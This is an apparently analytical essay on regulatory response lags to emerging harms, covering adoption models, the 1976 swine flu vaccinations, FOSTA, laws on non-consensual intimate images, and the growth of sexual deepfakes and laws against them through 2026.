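In their worked example, the chance that the technology will ever cause a disaster starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology are then stuck with it, and the yearly damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Learning about the risk is slow. By the model's formula, 20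 years without a disaster lower the chance of one only from 20% to about 8%.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a technology should spread more slowly if it improves faster. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Faster improvement also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller part of it. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, the result reverses, and a technology that improves faster should spread faster.

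In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until a set date. They warn that estimates of their model's inputs are very uncertain, and that faster adoption could be right if regulation can prevent misuse.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however many people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes this assumption and often reaches the opposite recommendation. In his two-period model, society discovers harm only through use, and wider use raises the chance of discovering it in time for the second period.

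For example, suppose an AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in each period. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but it reveals whether the AI is harmful. In the second period, society keeps the AI if it is safe and drops it if it is harmful, for an average gain of 0.7. Adopting is therefore worthwhile overall. If society can't drop the AI, it loses an average of 0.2 in the second period as well.

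Gans concludes that when regulators learn from use and can reverse adoption, the chance to learn is a reason to adopt faster. When adoption is irreversible, a planner who expects AI to do more good than harm should slow down, while one who expects slightly more harm than good may still want limited adoption as an experiment. If researchers can find the harms in laboratories without public use, learning is not a reason to adopt faster.

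He doubts that laboratories can do this when the harm depends on how people behave, since a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but have wider effects later. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a middle course. A regulator either allows immediate release or requires a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to decide between release and withdrawal.

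For a harm that is rare but growing, Gans's assumption fits better, because people are already using the product and regulators learn from real cases. But he also assumes society can drop a harmful technology as soon as it learns the truth. If withdrawal takes two years, adoption is in effect irreversible during that time, and a fast-growing harm can multiply many times. Neither model includes a delay in responding or a harm whose number of victims doubles every few months.

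Gans also mentions that early action may lead companies to stop inventing, a cost that government budgets leave out. He cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. The cost *C* of a strict AI rule should include the useful products that companies never develop, but their value is very hard to estimate.

The damage *D* can be just as hard to estimate. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) ask how anyone could estimate in advance the damages that Acemoglu and Lensman's thresholds require. They propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. The damage from a harm that has already begun is easier to estimate because a regulator can study the first victims, but it is still hard to predict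 how many more there will be.

### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that scientists thought was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 675,000 Americans. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers, so Congress made the federal government liable for injuries from the vaccine.

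Vaccinations began in October, and more than 40 million people had been vaccinated by mid-December. Officials then suspended the campaign after doctors noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among those vaccinated. The vaccine caused about one extra case per 100,000 people, or more than 400 in all. The flu never spread beyond Fort Dix. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner class the campaign as a genuine false alarm that led to some deaths and took resources away from other health risks.

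Paying for the vaccine was still a reasonable bet. If officials had seen only a 2% chance of a pandemic a tenth as deadly as the one in 1918, the expected toll would have been 1,350 deaths, and the $135 million would have come to $100,000 for each. Even a vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would have been a bargain by most standards.

Giving people the vaccine was a different decision from making it, because the government could store doses for later but could not take back an injection. By October nearly eight months had passed without the virus spreading, so a pandemic was much less likely than it had seemed in March. In 1978 Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, whom the next administration had asked to review the affair, criticised officials for treating manufacture and vaccination as a single decision.

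Officials had a serious reason for not stockpiling vaccine, since flu might spread across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people. Whether this response lag argument was right depends on how quickly the clinics could have worked. A stockpile would at least have removed the months needed for manufacture, a large part of the lag.

### The American law against sex-trafficking websites

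The 1976 campaign was a false alarm. In 2018 the United States acted against a real harm, sex trafficking through websites, but the law it passed, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), has produced few results. FOSTA made it a federal crime to run an online platform with the intent to promote prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the platform promotes the prostitution of five or more people or its owner recklessly disregards sex trafficking. Victims of these aggravated offences can sue for damages, and courts must order convicted owners to compensate trafficking victims.

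Congress told its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to find out how often victims received compensation or damages. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that by March 2021, almost three years after the law took effect, prosecutors had brought one case for an aggravated offence, against the owner of cityxguide.com. They had not sought compensation for victims. One person had sued for damages under the new provision, and the court had dismissed the case. In an earlier prosecution, in 2019, the judge acquitted the defendant of the basic offence.

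Prosecutors had little need for the new offence. From 2014 to 2020 they brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled such platforms, mostly under racketeering and money-laundering laws. Federal agents seized the largest site, Backpage.com, five days before FOSTA became law. Justice Department officials told GAO that they had brought few cases under FOSTA because the law was new and the older charges had worked.

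Meanwhile, many sites moved abroad, and buyers and sellers scattered among them. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, but foreign sites might ignore them, and requests through foreign governments could take months or years. According to a 2019 FBI document, the bureau was much less able to identify and locate trafficking victims and offenders after the seizure of Backpage. GAO could not separate the law's effects from those of the seizure because the two events came so close together.

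Other evidence suggests that the advertising moved elsewhere. *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (Goldman, 2022) summarises a study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, who found that the number of advertisements for commercial sex recovered, mostly on offshore sites. Goldman, a law professor, is openly critical of the law. Senator Warren's office's summary of the *SAFE SEX Workers Study Act* cites a 2022 survey in which almost 40% of sex workers reported more physical and sexual assault after the law passed. The summary, written to promote a bill that would fund research, also states that nobody has studied the law's effects nationally.

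Legislators had some warning that this could happen. When Craigslist, then the leading site, closed its adult section in 2010 under pressure from state attorneys general, the trade shifted to Backpage. For a measure like this, what matters most is how likely it is to work. If advertisers can move abroad within weeks, it will prevent almost no damage, and even certainty about the harm would not justify it. The same question applies to any AI rule that users can escape by switching to a foreign service or a downloaded model.

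### "Late lessons from early warnings"

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has published two collections of cases in which governments mostly acted too late. The first, from 2001, contains 14 case studies on subjects such as asbestos, BSE and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, lists the questions the case authors had to answer, including when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do. Answering those two questions comes close to measuring the response lag.

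Some of the delays did enormous harm. The environmental news site edie, in *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, mentions hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. It also reports that the EEA asked authors to judge past decisions by the knowledge and attitudes of the time, to avoid hindsight. That is sensible, but hindsight still affected the choice of cases. The editors chose hazards now known to be real, so the early warnings about them were bound to look good.

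The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* contained no examples of false alarms. The editors had asked industry representatives for some and found none suitable. The second volume (2013) tried to fill this gap with a chapter by Hansen and Tickner, who collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk.

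Only four cases passed. They were the 1976 swine flu campaign; food irradiation, which American authorities were slow to allow; Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease that led American farmers to plant too much corn in 1971; and the sweetener saccharin. American products containing saccharin had to carry a cancer warning from 1977 until 2000, even though a warning label is one of the easiest measures to withdraw.

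About a third of the 88 supposed false alarms that Hansen and Tickner reviewed turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. They judged the evidence still unsettled in another third, including mobile phones and brain tumours. Most of the rest were alarms that never led to regulation or cases where reducing one risk raised another. They concluded that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings and that fear of false alarms should not hold back precaution. They also cited leaked documents showing that some companies had recruited scientists and media experts to cast doubt on evidence against their products.

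The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of precautionary regulation, attacked the report in an article on Cambridge Network's website. It called the report highly political and the confidence standard a subjective judgement. It also objected that an alarm that led to no regulation could not count, however much harm it did. Hansen and Tickner classed the claimed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism as one such alarm. No regulator acted on the claim, but frightened parents did not vaccinate their children, some of whom caught dangerous diseases.

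Not all the critics wanted less regulation. Meynen (2013), writing from the environmental justice movement in *Late lessons from early warnings*, called the report a must-read for environmental policymakers but disliked that it split hazards into separate chapters.

How Hansen and Tickner gathered the 88 cases matters more than how they sorted them. Most came from four works written largely to expose exaggerated scares, so the result of four in 88 measures how often such writers had picked an example that met a strict test. It doesn't show what share of early warnings prove false. The missed warnings in the two volumes don't show that either, because the editors chose them for their seriousness.

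To estimate *p* from history, a researcher would need a list of all the credible warnings of one kind, compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out. The list would have to include warnings that faded away, which people seldom write books about.

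## Private sexual images shared without consent, 2004 to 2025

Non-consensual intimate images are sexual or nude images of a real person shared without their consent. Newspapers call the genuine ones "revenge porn", although revenge is often not the motive. Governments began passing laws against the practice well before AI could fabricate such images convincingly, when they had almost no data on how common it was.

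### From car windscreens to websites

In 2007 an American man allegedly copied DVDs of his ex-girlfriend performing sex acts and left them on the windscreens of random cars, with her name, address and phone number. *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (Citron and Franks, 2014) uses the case to show how the internet made such images easier to spread. A few years later he could have reached thousands of people with one upload, and the images could have appeared whenever an employer searched for her name. Camera phones also meant there were far more private images to misuse. By the mid-2010s, about half of Americans aged 18 to 26 had sent a nude or semi-nude photo of themselves, according to studies cited in *2017 Nationwide Online Study of Nonconsensual Porn Victimization and Perpetration* (Eaton, Jacobs and Ruvalcaba, 2017).

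The harm became widely visible in 2010. A New Zealand court convicted Joshua Ashby of distributing an "indecent model or object" after he posted a naked picture of his ex-girlfriend on Facebook. That year an American, Hunter Moore, opened IsAnyoneUp.com, which published nude pictures that users submitted, often with the full name and social media accounts of the person pictured. Moore sold the site in April 2012 to an anti-bullying website, which took it down (Good Morning America, 2012), but similar sites multiplied.

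Federal prosecutors indicted Moore in December 2013 for conspiring to hack into women's accounts to steal pictures. Publishing the pictures was not a federal crime, and a 1996 federal law largely shields websites from state charges over what their users post.

### What lawmakers knew

New Jersey outlawed sharing private sexual images without consent before the practice had a name. Its privacy act, which took effect in 2004, was meant for people who secretly film sexual activity. Barmore, in *Criminalization in context*, calls the state "an accidental pioneer" because its legislature never discussed revenge porn but wrote a clause broad enough to cover it. The clause made it a felony to disclose a sexually explicit image without the consent of the person shown, whatever the motive and whoever took the picture. A broad law like this can cover a harm that legislators did not foresee, but courts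 may take years to settle what it means. On its blog, the law firm Bennett & Bennett (2015) called the clause plainly unconstitutional and pointed out that no appeal court had interpreted it in eleven years.

California acted in 2013, before any national survey had measured how common the practice was. The bill's sponsor, Senator Anthony Cannella, argued in a memo quoted in CalCoastNews' *California lawmakers battling 'revenge porn'* (2013) that some victims had killed themselves. The figures in circulation came from a survey for McAfee, which sells security software. It suggested that one in ten former partners had threatened to post intimate pictures and that nearly 60% of those threats were carried out.

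Citron and Franks cited a 2013 study of 1,244 people, in which more than half of the victims said their pictures had appeared beside their full names and more than 80% reported severe distress. The study measured severity but could not establish how many people were victims. Citron and Franks also pointed to rising reports and a growing number of websites, but reports could have risen only because victims had begun to speak publicly.

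The stronger argument for new laws was that existing law left victims without help. Harassment laws usually required repeated acts, so they often did not cover a single upload. Police told Holly Jacobs, whose pictures had spread to hundreds of sites, that her ex-boyfriend owned the photos because she had given them to him. Prosecutors later charged him with a misdemeanour, then dropped the case because they could not justify a search warrant for such a minor offence. Copyright law helped only victims who had taken the picture themselves, and most could not afford to sue.

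None of these arguments depended on how fast the harm was growing. Some victims had already suffered badly, so even a modest number of cases could justify a new criminal offence, which had few drawbacks. The main disputed drawback was that it might punish lawful speech.

### The sequence of responses

California's first law applied only to people who had taken the picture themselves, so a man who posted a selfie his girlfriend had sent him committed no offence. Prosecutors also had to prove that the defendant intended to cause serious emotional distress and had caused it. California extended the law to selfies in 2014, and twelve more states passed laws that year. Barmore found them about evenly split between broad laws and laws that required an intent to harass or cause distress.

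Hackers published private pictures of the actress Jennifer Lawrence and other celebrities in August 2014. The following March, Reddit and Twitter banned intimate images posted without consent, and Facebook clarified that its rules forbade them. Google announced in June 2015 that it would remove such pictures from its search results if the person shown in them asked.

In April 2015 England and Wales made it a crime to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without consent and with intent to cause distress, with a maximum sentence of two years. Parliament extended the offence to threats to disclose in 2021. A new basic offence that requires no proof of intent to cause distress took effect in January 2024.

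By November 2016, 34 American states and the District of Columbia had laws against sharing private sexual images without consent. New York followed in 2019, six years after its lawmakers first considered such a law, and Massachusetts became the 49th state in 2024. South Carolina was the last, according to South Carolina Public Radio (2025). Its governor signed the law on 12 May 2025, a week before the president signed the federal Take It Down Act, which also covers fabricated images.

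In December 2021, the charity behind the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline launched StopNCII with Facebook's owner, Meta. The free service tries to stop images from spreading. An adult selects the picture on their own phone or computer, and software on the device turns it into a hash, a short code that works as a fingerprint. Only the code leaves the device. Participating companies compare it with the codes of pictures on their services and take down matches that break their rules. In a 2017 trial in Australia, Facebook had asked people to send it the actual pictures, which many would understandably refuse to do. StopNCII still can't help people who don't have a copy of the picture, and it doesn't cover sites that haven't joined.

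Computing the response lag requires choosing a date for the first credible warning. The end of 2010 is a reasonable choice, since by then a court had convicted an offender and a website had made a business of the abuse.

| Response | Date | Time since the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| California's first law | October 2013 | 2 years 9 months |
| Bans by Reddit and Twitter | March 2015 | 4 years 2 months |
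| Offence in England and Wales | April 2015 | 4 years 3 months |
| Laws in 34 US states | November 2016 | 5 years 10 months |
| StopNCII | December 2021 | 10 years 11 months |
| English offence without proof of intent to cause distress | January 2024 | 13 years 1 month |
| Law in the last US state | May 2025 | 14 years 4 months |

Measuring from April 2012, when IsAnyoneUp closed, would shorten each lag by about 16 months. But the lags are minimums, because they end when a measure began, not when it worked. Until 2015, no California law covered a woman whose ex-boyfriend posted a sexual selfie she had taken.

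### Why the surveys disagree

*Nonconsensual Image Sharing* (Lenhart, Ybarra and Price-Feeney, 2016), written for the research institute Data & Society, reported what Lenhart called the first national survey of the problem. By then two-thirds of US states had passed laws on it. Lenhart told Business Insider that her team had wondered whether anybody would answer yes. Six months later the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a campaign group for victims, published a survey by Eaton and colleagues. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reported a 2023 survey of ten countries, including Mexico and South Korea.

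| Survey | Sample | What it asked about | Image shared | Shared or threatened | Any abuse covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenhart and colleagues | 3,002 US internet users aged 15 and over, by phone, 2016 | Nude or nearly nude images posted online to harm or embarrass | 2% | 4% | – |
| Eaton and colleagues | 3,044 US adults recruited through Facebook adverts, 2016–17 | Sexually explicit images shared in any way, for any reason | 8% | 12.8% | – |
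| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults in ten countries, from online panels, 2023 | Nude or sexual images posted, sent or shown without permission since age 18 | 12.3% | – | 22.6% |

In these surveys, the estimated share of people affected ranges from one in fifty to more than one in five. Chance explains little of the gap, because the margin of error on Lenhart's 2% is about half a percentage point.

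Much of the gap comes from what the surveys counted. Umbach's 22.6% includes people who were photographed without permission, threatened, hacked or digitally altered into a nude, even if no picture was ever shared. The 12.3% is the figure to compare with the other two. Even then, showing friends a sexual picture of a girlfriend on a phone counts in Umbach's survey and probably in Eaton's, but not in Lenhart's, because nothing was posted online.

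Eaton and colleagues also asked whether people had shared such images themselves, and 159 said they had. Of these, 79% said they were just sharing with friends and meant no harm, and only 12% said they were upset with the person or wanted to hurt them. People who admit to this probably play down their motives. Still, a survey question or law limited to images posted "to harm or embarrass" would miss many cases.

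The samples also differed. Lenhart's came from calls to landlines and mobile phones and represented American internet users. Eaton's came from people who clicked on adverts, some of which mentioned sharing nude images online, and people whose own images had been shared may have been more likely to click. Of Eaton's sample, 39% were students and 24% described themselves as gay, lesbian or bisexual. Umbach and colleagues found that LGBTQ+ people were nearly twice as likely as others to be victims, and people under 35 about twice as likely as older people. Eaton and colleagues warned against applying their results to the whole country. Lenhart's figure may also be too low because some people will not tell a phone interviewer what they would report in an on-screen survey.

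Some of the difference may be real growth. In Umbach's survey, 14.0% of American respondents said somebody had shared an image of them, compared with 8.0% in Eaton's survey about six and a half years earlier. Taken at face value, that is a doubling time of about eight years. The Australian figure rose from 11.0% in a 2017 government survey to 15.9%, which gives a doubling time of about eleven and a half years. Umbach and colleagues think abuse may have risen, partly because people spent more time online during the pandemic, but they advise caution because the surveys used different methods. The figures also count anyone who has ever had an image shared, so they would be slow to show a fall in new cases.

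A wide definition also counts people who report no harm. In Umbach's survey, 61.4% of victims reported at least one harm from their most significant experience, most often to their mental health. The victims who reported harm made up about 14% of all respondents. Men and women were victims at the same rate, but women were more likely to report harm.

Even the lowest estimate, 2% of American internet users, amounts to several million people, so the concern was justified. But no survey existed when California, New Jersey and the states of the 2014 wave passed their laws, and the later surveys each asked a different question. As a result, nobody can trace how the harm grew or say whether it was rising quickly or had nearly levelled off when the first laws passed.

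### The free-speech objection

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposed California's bill in 2013. In a statement quoted by Courthouse News, it argued that the Constitution protects the posting of otherwise lawful images, even offensive or distressing ones, unless the post is a true threat or breaks another law, such as one against stalking. Citron and Franks replied that governments already restrict, without much protest, speech that reveals trade secrets or commits fraud, and that consent to show a picture to one person does not extend to everyone else.

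The worry about badly drafted laws had some basis. Arizona's 2014 law had no exception for newsworthy images and did not require intent to harm. Booksellers, publishers and the ACLU sued, the state agreed not to enforce the law, and the legislature narrowed it in 2016. In the meantime, the law did not protect victims for nearly two years.

When an American law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The state must show a compelling reason for the law and restrict no more speech than necessary. Most laws fail this test. Barmore had recommended that states avoid this test by treating these images as obscenity, which the constitution does not protect. In *State v. VanBuren* (2018), the Vermont Supreme Court rejected the obscenity argument but upheld the state's law under strict scrutiny, citing the state's interest in protecting privacy and the law's limits,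 which included a requirement of intent to harm. The defendant had allegedly opened a man's Facebook account and posted nude pictures that another woman had sent him. The court still ordered her case dismissed in 2019, because prosecutors had not shown that the woman could reasonably expect him to keep the pictures private.

The Illinois law did not require intent to harm, which made it a harder case. Bethany Austin had found nude pictures of a neighbour among her fiancé's messages. After the engagement ended, she sent some of them to family and friends with a letter giving her side of the story. A trial judge struck down the law, but in *People v. Austin* (2019) the Illinois Supreme Court restored it by five votes to two. The majority treated the law as a privacy rule, like those protecting medical records, and applied a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. The two dissenting judges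 thought strict scrutiny applied and that the law failed it because it did not require a malicious purpose. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020.

A Texas appeals court struck down the state's law in 2018 because it could punish someone who forwarded a picture without knowing that the person shown had expected it to stay private. The state's highest criminal court reversed the decision in *Ex parte Jones* (2021), reading the law as applying only to people who knew that they lacked consent and that the picture was private, or who consciously ignored the risk. Between the two decisions, the legislature had amended the law to require intent to harm.

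These courts all accepted that some form of the offence is constitutional, but they disagreed on whether it must require intent to harm. Foley (2021), in *But, I Didn't Mean to Hurt You*, argues that the constitution does not require it. South Carolina's law punishes sharing with or without intent to harm, but sets lower penalties where there is no such intent. The rulings came five to eight years after California's law, so most states had to legislate before they knew what the courts would accept.

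### Whether the laws reduced the harm

Prosecutors in England and Wales started 206 cases in the first year of the new offence and 465 in the second. The increase almost certainly reflects police and victims learning that the offence existed rather than a doubling of the harm. The charity Refuge obtained figures from 24 police forces covering January 2019 to July 2022 and found that only about 4% of recorded offences led to a charge or summons. In the United States, cases fall under fifty state codes, and there is no comparable national count.

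Removal figures are just as hard to interpret. When StopNCII began, the Revenge Porn Helpline said it had already had more than 200,000 images taken down, over 90% of those it had reported to websites. This helped the people in them, but nobody knows how many images were never reported. In Umbach's survey, 30.9% of victims had told nobody. Those who acted, whether by going to the police, contacting a website or confronting the offender, more often found it unhelpful than helpful.

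Umbach and colleagues doubt that laws alone lower prevalence, noting that rates were high in some countries with comprehensive legislation. The share of adults who reported any abuse was 24.5% in Australia and 24.2% in the United States, against 13.6% in Poland and 15.0% in the Netherlands, two countries they list as lacking legislation. The comparison is weak because Poland made sharing private sexual images without consent a crime in 2010, and the Netherlands did so in 2020. Attitudes to nudity also differ between countries, and people who have heard of a law may be more likely to recognise what happened to them as abuse.

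Said and McNealey, in *Nonconsensual Distribution of Intimate Images*, surveyed 713 young American adults after 48 states had passed laws against sharing such images without consent. Respondents who had shared somebody's images this way were much more likely to have been victims themselves. A single survey taken after the laws passed cannot show whether sharing had become less common.

American states could have provided much better evidence, because they passed their laws at different times over more than a decade. If a survey had asked people in every state the same question each year from 2013, researchers could have checked whether new cases fell in the states that passed a law early, compared with states that had not yet passed one. Umbach and colleagues recommend adding such questions to crime surveys that governments already run, such as the National Crime Victimization Survey. This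 would have cost little in 2013, but a survey that starts now cannot collect data from the years before the laws.

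## Sexual deepfakes of adults, 2017 to 2026

When the first states outlawed sharing private sexual images, nobody had measured how common the practice was. Sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images or videos of real, identifiable people, were measured sooner. Companies began counting them about a year after they appeared, but counted videos on websites, which is a poor guide to how many people are harmed.

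### The first counts

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user of that name, who opened a forum in November 2017 for putting the faces of famous women into pornographic videos with machine-learning software. Reddit closed the forum in February 2018, and dedicated websites took its place. In December 2018 Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sells deepfake detection, counted 7,964 deepfake videos online. Seven months later it counted 14,678, of which 96% were pornographic (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019, *The State of Deepfakes*).

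Deeptrace searched the ten most popular pornography sites for the word "deepfake", found dedicated deepfake sites through Google and forum links, and recorded every video those sites listed. Its search covered only the English-speaking internet. The pornographic videos showed only women, 99% of whom worked in entertainment. More than 1,300 of the videos featured the same ten women, so the number of videos could grow quickly without many new victims.

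Deeptrace later changed its name to Sensity and kept counting. Discover's *Deepfakes* reported 49,081 videos, a total The Hindu dated to June 2020. *What Photo History Can Tell Us About the Threat of Deep-Fake Tech* (Schonauer, 2022) gave the figure for December 2020.

| Date of count | Videos found | Doubling time since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 7,964 | – |
| June–July 2019 | 14,678 | 8 months |
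| June 2020 | 49,081 | 6 months |
| December 2020 | 85,047 | 8 months |

Sensity described this growth as doubling roughly every six months. Over the full two years, the doubling time was closer to seven months, but the growth was still fast and unusually regular.

That pace doesn't seem to have lasted. UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the United Nations' information centre for Western Europe, gives an estimate that deepfake videos were 550% more prevalent in 2023 than in 2019. If the 2019 figure was Deeptrace's 14,678, the 2023 total was about 95,000. Doubling every six months from December 2020 would have produced 2.7 million by the middle of 2023, and doubling every eight months would still have produced more than a million.

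Growth may have nearly stopped after 2020, or whoever counted in 2023 may have searched differently. Part of the explanation is probably that abuse moved from videos to still pictures, which the counts left out. In October 2020 Sensity itself reported that a bot on the messaging app Telegram had made fake nude pictures of more than 100,000 women from ordinary photos. Many of these women were not famous. A regulator who relied on the video counts might have seen an S-curve flattening out while a cheaper kind of abuse spread beyond celebrities.

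### The forecast of eight million

The most quoted number about deepfakes is a forecast. In early 2025, the UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public* projected that people would share eight million deepfakes that year, up from 500,000 in 2023.

The smaller figure came from DeepMedia, another company that sells detection tools. *Deepfaking it* (2023), a Reuters article, reported DeepMedia's forecast, made during 2023, that social media users worldwide would share about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes that year. *Deepfake Statistics*, a web page by the security company Bright Defense, also credits the eight million figure to DeepMedia and Reuters.

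Doubling every six months turns 500,000 into exactly eight million in two years. Somebody probably applied the growth rate that Sensity had reported in 2020 to DeepMedia's estimate, although Sensity had counted videos on websites and DeepMedia was estimating posts on social media, including fake voices. The result depends heavily on the rate. DeepMedia also told Reuters that video deepfakes had tripled in a year and voice deepfakes had grown eightfold. At the video rate, 500,000 would become 4.5 million in two years, and at the voice rate it would become 32 million.

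No published count confirms the forecast, but in February 2026 the UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* stated as fact, without a source, that around eight million deepfakes were shared in 2025. In *1,500% Surge in Deepfakes*, Colman thought the projection was low compared with what his company, Reality Defender, had observed. Reality Defender also sells deepfake detection. The true number could be well above or below eight million.

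A growth rate often quoted beside the forecast is inconsistent with it. An article in Fortune (2025) cited the security firm DeepStrike for both the rise from 500,000 to eight million deepfakes and "annual growth nearing 900%". A sixteenfold rise over two years is 300% a year, whereas growth of 900% a year would have meant 50 million deepfakes in 2025. The 900% figure was also at least four years old, as Letzing (2021) had used it in an article for the World Economic Forum.

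Counts of reported incidents are much smaller. Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, found 580 deepfake incidents in the first half of 2025, against 150 in 2024 and 64 in the seven years before that. Only 23% involved explicit content. Cases usually reached the database because a journalist wrote about them, so the rise partly reflects growing press interest. An official could honestly quote either 580 or eight million for roughly the same period, but neither is the number of people harmed.

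### How many people say they are victims

Surveys are a more direct way to count victims. In a 2023 survey of ten countries by Umbach and colleagues, 2.2% of adults said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes, and 1.8% admitted to making or sharing them, or to something similar. Another 12.3% said somebody had shared a sexual image of them without permission, so this older abuse was more than five times as common.

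A few wrong answers can distort a survey result as low as 2.2%. If one respondent in a hundred reported being a victim by mistake, nearly half of the apparent victims would not be victims. The survey could also undercount victims, because some people never learn that a fake of them exists. Even if the true figure was 1%, that would be about 2.6 million adults in the United States, more than 25 times the number of videos anyone had found worldwide.

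Teenagers report more sexual deepfakes than adults do. The child-protection charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in 2024, and 6% said somebody had made a deepfake nude of them. About one in eight knew someone this had happened to. UNRIC cites a study that surveyed samples of children in 11 countries and estimated from their answers that somebody had turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children into sexually explicit deepfakes. In the worst-affected countries, the estimate was about one child in 25.

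These surveys show that the harm is no longer confined to celebrities, but they can't be used to estimate a doubling time, because they used different questions and age groups and none has repeated its question over several years. Polls about exposure are even less useful. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that 43% of people aged 16 and over believed they had come across a deepfake in the previous six months, but a person can see a fake video of a politician without being a victim.

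### The first laws, 2019 to 2024

Virginia extended its law on genuine images to cover deepfakes in July 2019, and California gave victims the right to sue that October, as Tech Brew (2019) reported. Both acted within two years of the Reddit forum, which was quicker than the first response to genuine images, partly because Virginia only had to amend an existing law. At the time, nearly all the known victims were famous women. Waiting for evidence that ordinary people were affected would have delayed the laws by at least another year, and the Telegram bot was already running by then.

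Other American states followed one by one. Congress did not act for years, although the subject came up again whenever somebody famous was targeted. In January 2024, one fake sexual image of Taylor Swift drew more than 45 million views on X before the platform removed it.

South Korea had an early warning when Deeptrace found that South Korean singers made up a quarter of the people in the pornographic videos it counted. In 2020 the country made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes with intent to distribute them. In August 2024, journalists and victims exposed Telegram groups, many of them organised by school or university, in which members exchanged fake nudes of classmates, teachers and relatives. About a month later, on 26 September, the National Assembly raised the maximum sentence for making sexual deepfakes from five years to seven, dropped the need to prove intent to distribute, and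 made possessing or watching them a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

South Korean police figures for 2024 show how a scandal changes the number of reported cases. Police recorded 445 cases from January to 27 August, or 1.9 a day. They began a special crackdown on 28 August and recorded 757 more by the end of the year, or six a day. Victims had learned that the police would take them seriously, and many of the pictures they reported must have been made earlier, so the number of deepfakes almost certainly did not triple when the crackdown began.

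Of the 682 suspects police caught that year, 548 were teenagers. Strict criminal laws cause harm that repeal can't undo, and here that harm falls mostly on young people, some of them barely older than their victims.

### The Take It Down Act

The United States passed its first federal law on the subject, the Take It Down Act, in 2025. The House of Representatives approved it by 409 votes to 2, and the president signed it on 19 May. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether real or fabricated, with up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult. The criminal provision took effect immediately. The act also gave platforms a year to prepare for a removal requirement. They must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

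The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026, eight and a half years after the Reddit forum opened and 21 months after the South Korean scandal. It covers websites and apps that mainly offer material posted by their users, and sites that publish non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. Email services and internet providers are exempt. The FTC (2026) enforces the duty and has set up a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests. A week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the duty.

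Enforcement has barely begun. When the removal rule took effect, federal prosecutors had won one conviction under the law's criminal provisions and had just announced two arrests, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Platforms that break the rule risk civil penalties. The FTC advises platforms to use hashes, the digital fingerprints that StopNCII relies on, to keep removed images from reappearing.

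Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the 48-hour rule would lead platforms to delete lawful material, because a platform can be fined for leaving up an illegal image but is protected if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had long wanted a federal criminal law, shared the worry about the removal section. American copyright law has a similar removal system, but it lets the person who posted the material contest the removal and makes people who knowingly file false claims liable for damages. The Take It Down Act does neither, so somebody could use it to remove a news photograph, consensual adult material or an unflattering picture that is not sexual. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online.

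In 2024 researchers at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude pictures of invented women on X. They reported half of them as copyright violations, and X removed all 25 within about a day. They reported the other half under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity, and three weeks later X had removed none. In this small test of one platform, legal liability got images taken down, which is what victims need. It may also get them taken down without much checking, which is what the critics fear.

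No one knows how often platforms remove the wrong thing under the new act, and that will probably not change soon, because the act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or refuse. Requiring them to do so would be one of the easiest ways to find out whether the law needs an appeal procedure.

### Grok, winter 2025–26

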